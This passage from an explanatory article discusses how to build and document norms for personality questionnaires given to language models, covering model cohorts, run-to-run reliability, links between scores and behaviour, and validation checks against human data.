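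Recalculation doesn't help when a model answers an item that means something different for it than for a person, such as one about getting stressed easily. A high T-score for emotional stability therefore shows that the model answered as an unusually calm person would, not that it is calmer than most people.

### A cohort of models

Comparing models with one another avoids the mismatch between models and people. The IRIS benchmark, from *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?*, uses a fixed cohort of models to measure fairness, and a personality test could use the same kind of cohort.

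The researchers tested seven models and adjusted the scoring so that the median model scored about 60 on each dimension. They call this the Inaugural Standard. The cut-off stays at 60 for later models, even if most of them pass it. They would publish a new, separately labelled standard if, for example, more than five models from different institutions scored above 85 on at least two dimensions. Old results would keep their original label.

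A fixed standard avoids the moving-norm problem, in which an update changes the score and the norm together. The researchers also advise against z-scores based on whichever models are in the current test set, because adding one model would change every other model's score.

However, seven models are very few. On balanced representation in generated images, for example, the median model, VILA-U, scored 59.87 and the next model below it scored 56.78. Replacing the strongest model with another weak one would have lowered the median to that score. With seven independent models, the mean of a T-score would have a standard error of 3.8 points, and the SD would be uncertain by about a quarter. The cohort also doesn't represent the largest models, because the researchers chose models that run on a consumer graphics card.

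The scoring formula can make small differences look large:

score = S × e^(−K × distance from perfect fairness)

The researchers set S and K by hand. On the same dimension, BLIP3-o is only about 13% further from perfect fairness than Bagel, but scores 35 to Bagel's 83. They acknowledge that their scaling may exaggerate gaps, and also publish the unscaled distances. A personality norm should likewise come with raw scores.

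Models with shared ancestry make a cohort smaller than it looks. In Shao and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly identical profiles, and GPT-5.4 resembled GPT-5.4-mini. Suppose the two models in each pair correlate at 0.9, an invented figure, and all the other models are independent. The effective sample size is then

N_eff = 9² / (9 + 4 × 0.9) = 6.4

The figure of 4 includes each pair twice, once in each direction. But a developer can't just keep one model per company, because Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite had clearly different profiles.

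A cohort also does not guarantee measurement invariance. In a position paper, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out that companies fine-tune models to different degrees and on different data, so a test may not measure the same thing in all of them.

### Repeated runs

Running a questionnaire repeatedly with the default persona measures its consistency, not its standing in a group. Shao and colleagues measured consistency with an intraclass correlation:

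ICC = (MS_items − MS_error) / (MS_items + (k − 1) × MS_error)

Here k is the number of runs, MS_items measures how much the average answer differs between items, and MS_error measures the remaining inconsistency. The ICC was high for most models. Both versions of GPT-5.4 gave very consistent answers, while Kimi K2's answers varied more.

This version of the ICC ignores shifts that affect every item equally. If a model's answers were all one point higher in the second run, the ICC would still be 1, although the raw scores behind a T-score would have changed considerably. Developers should therefore also report the SD of each trait score between runs, which gives the T-score's random error:

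standard error in T-score points = 10 × SD between runs / (norm SD × √k)

If the SD between five runs is 0.1, the standard error of their mean is 0.6 points with a human norm SD of 0.7, but 2.6 points with a simulated norm SD of 0.17. The compressed variance of the simulated norms therefore magnifies random error as well as real differences.

Repeated runs are also a poor sample for testing a questionnaire's factor structure. One person who took an open-mindedness test 100 times would probably produce low loadings, because their open-mindedness would barely change between attempts. Sühr and colleagues compared the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" in 470 people and 100 runs of GPT-4. Its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 in people and 0.25 in GPT-4, so the trait explained 36% of the variance in people's answers but 6% in the model's. They conclude that the item can't measure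 GPT-4's personality, but the low loading may instead come from using repeated runs.

### Scores tied to behaviour

In criterion scoring, a developer interprets a score by what it predicts. This requires evidence that questionnaire answers are related to behaviour. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* examined this relationship in eight open-weight models.

The researchers used 104 real user queries, each with five possible responses. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how closely the responses matched their own thinking, and these ratings linked some responses to Big Five traits. The researchers calculated how likely each model was to generate each response, then ranked the five traits by these probabilities and by the model's questionnaire scores.

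Rankings from two Big Five questionnaires, one with 44 items and one with 10, correlated at 0.77 on average. But the ranking from the responses correlated at only 0.26 with the longer questionnaire and 0.11 with the shorter one. For individual models, the correlation with the longer questionnaire ranged from −0.50 to 0.90, although a correlation based on five ranks is very imprecise. People's questionnaire scores helped predict which responses they identified with, so the correlations for models aren't weak simply because the responses are unrelated to personality.

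These correlations compare traits within one model. For a cut-off, a developer needs to know whether models with higher scores on one trait behave differently from models with lower scores. If r is that correlation, then

error when predicting from the score = √(1 − r²) × error without the score

At r = 0.3, the questionnaire reduces the error by only 5%. At r = 0.8, it reduces it by 40%.

Even a strong correlation may not make the questionnaire worthwhile. A developer who has measured how often a model endorses users' false statements can report that rate directly. The questionnaire is useful only if it predicts behaviour that is expensive to test, or many kinds of behaviour at once.

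### Tests designed for AI

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop giving human tests to models and develop tests specifically for AI. They compare current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists choose a human test's items and validate its scores in a defined human population. A model doesn't belong to that population, and the trait the test measures may not exist in models.

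Before collecting a norm sample, a developer has to decide what counts as one test-taker, define the population and identify traits on which its members differ. Sühr and colleagues suggest that a trait such as anxiety may be meaningless for models. They also point out that studying models has an advantage over human psychology, because researchers can change a model's training or context and check whether its score changes as their theory predicts.

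They don't offer a finished test or define the population, and worry that models may change too quickly for anyone to define one. But they accept that benchmarks can rank models usefully without measuring a trait such as intelligence. By the same reasoning, a developer might rank models on a questionnaire without being able to interpret the T-score differences between them.

In *The Artificial Personality Model*, Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire about conversational agents and tested it in three experiments with 395 people. Agreeableness and conscientiousness partly carried over from human personality, but extraversion did not emerge as a separate dimension. In the third experiment, the BFI-2 had poor reliability and a factor structure that the researchers couldn't interpret. Their own questionnaire gave more encouraging results. It measures the personality that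 users perceive in an agent, so norms could come from people's ratings of many different assistants, without simulated respondents.

Dregger and colleagues also describe a questionnaire that Contreras developed in 2026 from language models' own answers. Its five factors are responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. If such a questionnaire has no human norms, simulated respondents can't estimate them, but they could still show how guarded or verbose a model's default persona is compared with the other characters it can play.

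### What a norm sample must document

The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. They made the 2014 edition free to read in 2021, according to NCME's *Testing Standards* page. A revision is under way, and NCME's *President's Message* (2026) said in June that it was on track for public comment in early autumn.

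*Norms and Standardized Scores* quotes the 2014 requirements for reporting norms. The table below lists them on the left, with suggested equivalents for simulated respondents on the right.

| Required for any norm sample | Equivalent for simulated respondents |
|---|---|
| Population sampled | Intended population: people, one model's characters, or the characters of models in general |
| Sampling procedures | Source and full list of personas, exact prompts, temperature and other sampling settings, how answers were read |
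| Participation rates | Share of items answered, refusals, blocked personas, number of retries |
| Weighting | Share of each type of persona, number of prompts per persona |
| Dates of testing | Dates and exact model version |
| Descriptive statistics | Mean, SD and histogram for each trait, list of items that everyone answered identically |
| Precision of the norms | Standard errors based on independent personas, range of results across prompts |

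The Standards also say that the population should include people with whom test users will ordinarily want to compare their test-takers. A developer should therefore explain why test users would want to compare an assistant with, say, 1,000 PersonaChat characters.

Shao and colleagues' study shows why the smaller details matter. They tried each item up to five times and kept the first valid answer, so a model that refused four times and then chose "agree" counts as having answered. With a single attempt, the participation rate would have been lower. They left the temperature at each company's default, so another researcher might not be able to reproduce the setting if a company later changed its default. They tested one prompt wording in April 2026 and the other in June, so they can't fully separate the effect of the wording from changes to the models in between.

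### Checks against human and behavioural data

Good documentation doesn't make a norm accurate. If simulated respondents stand for people, their scores have to match human scores closely enough for the T-scores to be usable. Let d be the error in the simulated mean, in human SDs, and c the simulated SD as a share of the human SD. Then

T on simulated norms = 50 + (T on human norms − 50 − 10d) / c

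If d is between −0.1 and 0.1, and c is between 0.9 and 1.1, no T-score from 35 to 65 changes by more than three points. In the worst case, for example, a 35 becomes a 32. A developer who accepts errors of that size could use these limits for the first two checks:

| Check | Measurable test | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Difference between the means, in human SDs | 0.1 |
| Spread | Simulated SD of scale scores divided by the human SD | 0.9 to 1.1 |
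| Percentiles | Largest gap in percentile rank for the same raw score | 5 percentiles |
| Groups | The first three tests within each group that has its own norms | The same limits |
| Factor structure | Congruence of item loadings with human loadings | At least 0.95 |
| Invariance | Fall in the CFI at each level, up to residual invariance | At most 0.010 |
| Links between traits | Difference from the human correlation, for each pair of traits | 0.1 |
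| Behaviour | Correlation between trait scores and independently rated behaviour | Within 0.1 of the human correlation |

The limits for congruence and the CFI are conventional. The other limits are reasonable starting points rather than established standards, and a developer should choose them before seeing the results. Peng and colleagues' digital twins would fail the first check because their average error was 0.35 human SDs.

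Even if the simulated mean has no random error, checking it to within 0.1 SD takes about 400 people, since (1.96 / 0.1)² is 384. That is twice the minimum EFPA accepts for human norms, so checking each new norm this way would save little. Developing the method on some questionnaires that already have human norms and testing it on others would be more efficient. Passing on all the held-back questionnaires would give some reason to trust the method on a new one. Cummins's finding that accuracy on one scale barely predicted accuracy on another suggests that this test would be hard to pass. A method that uses the human SD to correct the simulated one would also have to pass without using the human answers to the held-back questionnaires.

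For the behavioural check, the developer gives the personas realistic tasks as well as the questionnaire. Someone who doesn't know the personas' questionnaire scores then rates their responses to the tasks. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* gives reason to expect difficulty with this check. The study gave seven models eight demographic prompts, such as being over 80 or left-wing, and compared the resulting changes in the models' values with real group differences in the European Social Survey. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns of change point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

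The average similarity was 0.60 on one values questionnaire and 0.47 on another, but −0.03 for the probabilities of responses to user queries. The personas therefore gave human-like questionnaire answers, but how they would respond to users did not change to match. Their questionnaire answers also changed more than three times as much as the human differences would justify, which fits the evidence of caricature.

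Personas with explicitly stated traits might do better, since Serapio-García and colleagues found that such traits also appeared in social media posts the models wrote. The demographic experiment measured values, not Big Five traits, and used fixed responses rather than free text.

If the simulated respondents represent a model's characters rather than people, human averages and standard deviations don't matter. The developer still has to show that the items measure a coherent trait among those characters, that the trait appears in their behaviour, and that the default persona's position stays similar when another defensible set of personas is used.

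### Where simulated respondents are useful

Developers can try out items on simulated respondents before recruiting people. Milano and Marocco recommend this use, but they advise against using simulated samples for norms. Developers can look for items that personas misunderstand, refuse to answer or all answer identically.

Researchers can also use simulated respondents to compare different wordings of the same item. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* rewrote 84 items to make the trait less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The trait an item was meant to measure explained 49% of the variance in a model's item scores with the original Big Five items and 24% with the rewritten ones. These results are for default personas, but giving both versions to simulated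 respondents would show whether their consistency also depends on recognising the trait.

Trials with simulated personas are better at showing that an item can produce different answers than at showing that it can't. If friendly and hostile personas answer an item differently, the model can at least tell them apart on that item. But real people might still disagree on an item that every persona answers identically, as Singaporeans did about benefit fraud, so a developer who deleted all such items could lose good ones.

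Simulated respondents can also help find floor and ceiling effects, which occur when many test-takers score near the bottom or top of a scale. Suppose, using invented figures, that the default persona scores 4.8 out of 5 on agreeableness and a persona described as extremely agreeable scores 4.9. The scale then has almost no room to register an updated model that is more agreeable, and the developer needs items that are harder to agree with. The IRIS researchers would detect a ceiling effect only after several new models had scored far above the cut-off, whereas simulated respondents with extreme traits could reveal one before the developer publishes the test.

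Simulated respondents can also show the range of personalities a model can simulate. A developer can publish the list of personas and report where the default persona ranks among them, for example "more agreeable than 170 of these 200 characters". A rank doesn't depend on the standard deviation, so variance compression distorts it much less than it distorts a T-score. The rank still depends on which characters are on the list.

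Repeating the map with the same personas after a model update can show changes that would not appear in the default persona's score. If the lowest agreeableness score among the characters rose from 1.4 to 2.6 (invented figures), the updated model might have become worse at playing hostile characters. That would matter to a company that uses the model to write fiction or to train staff to deal with angry customers.
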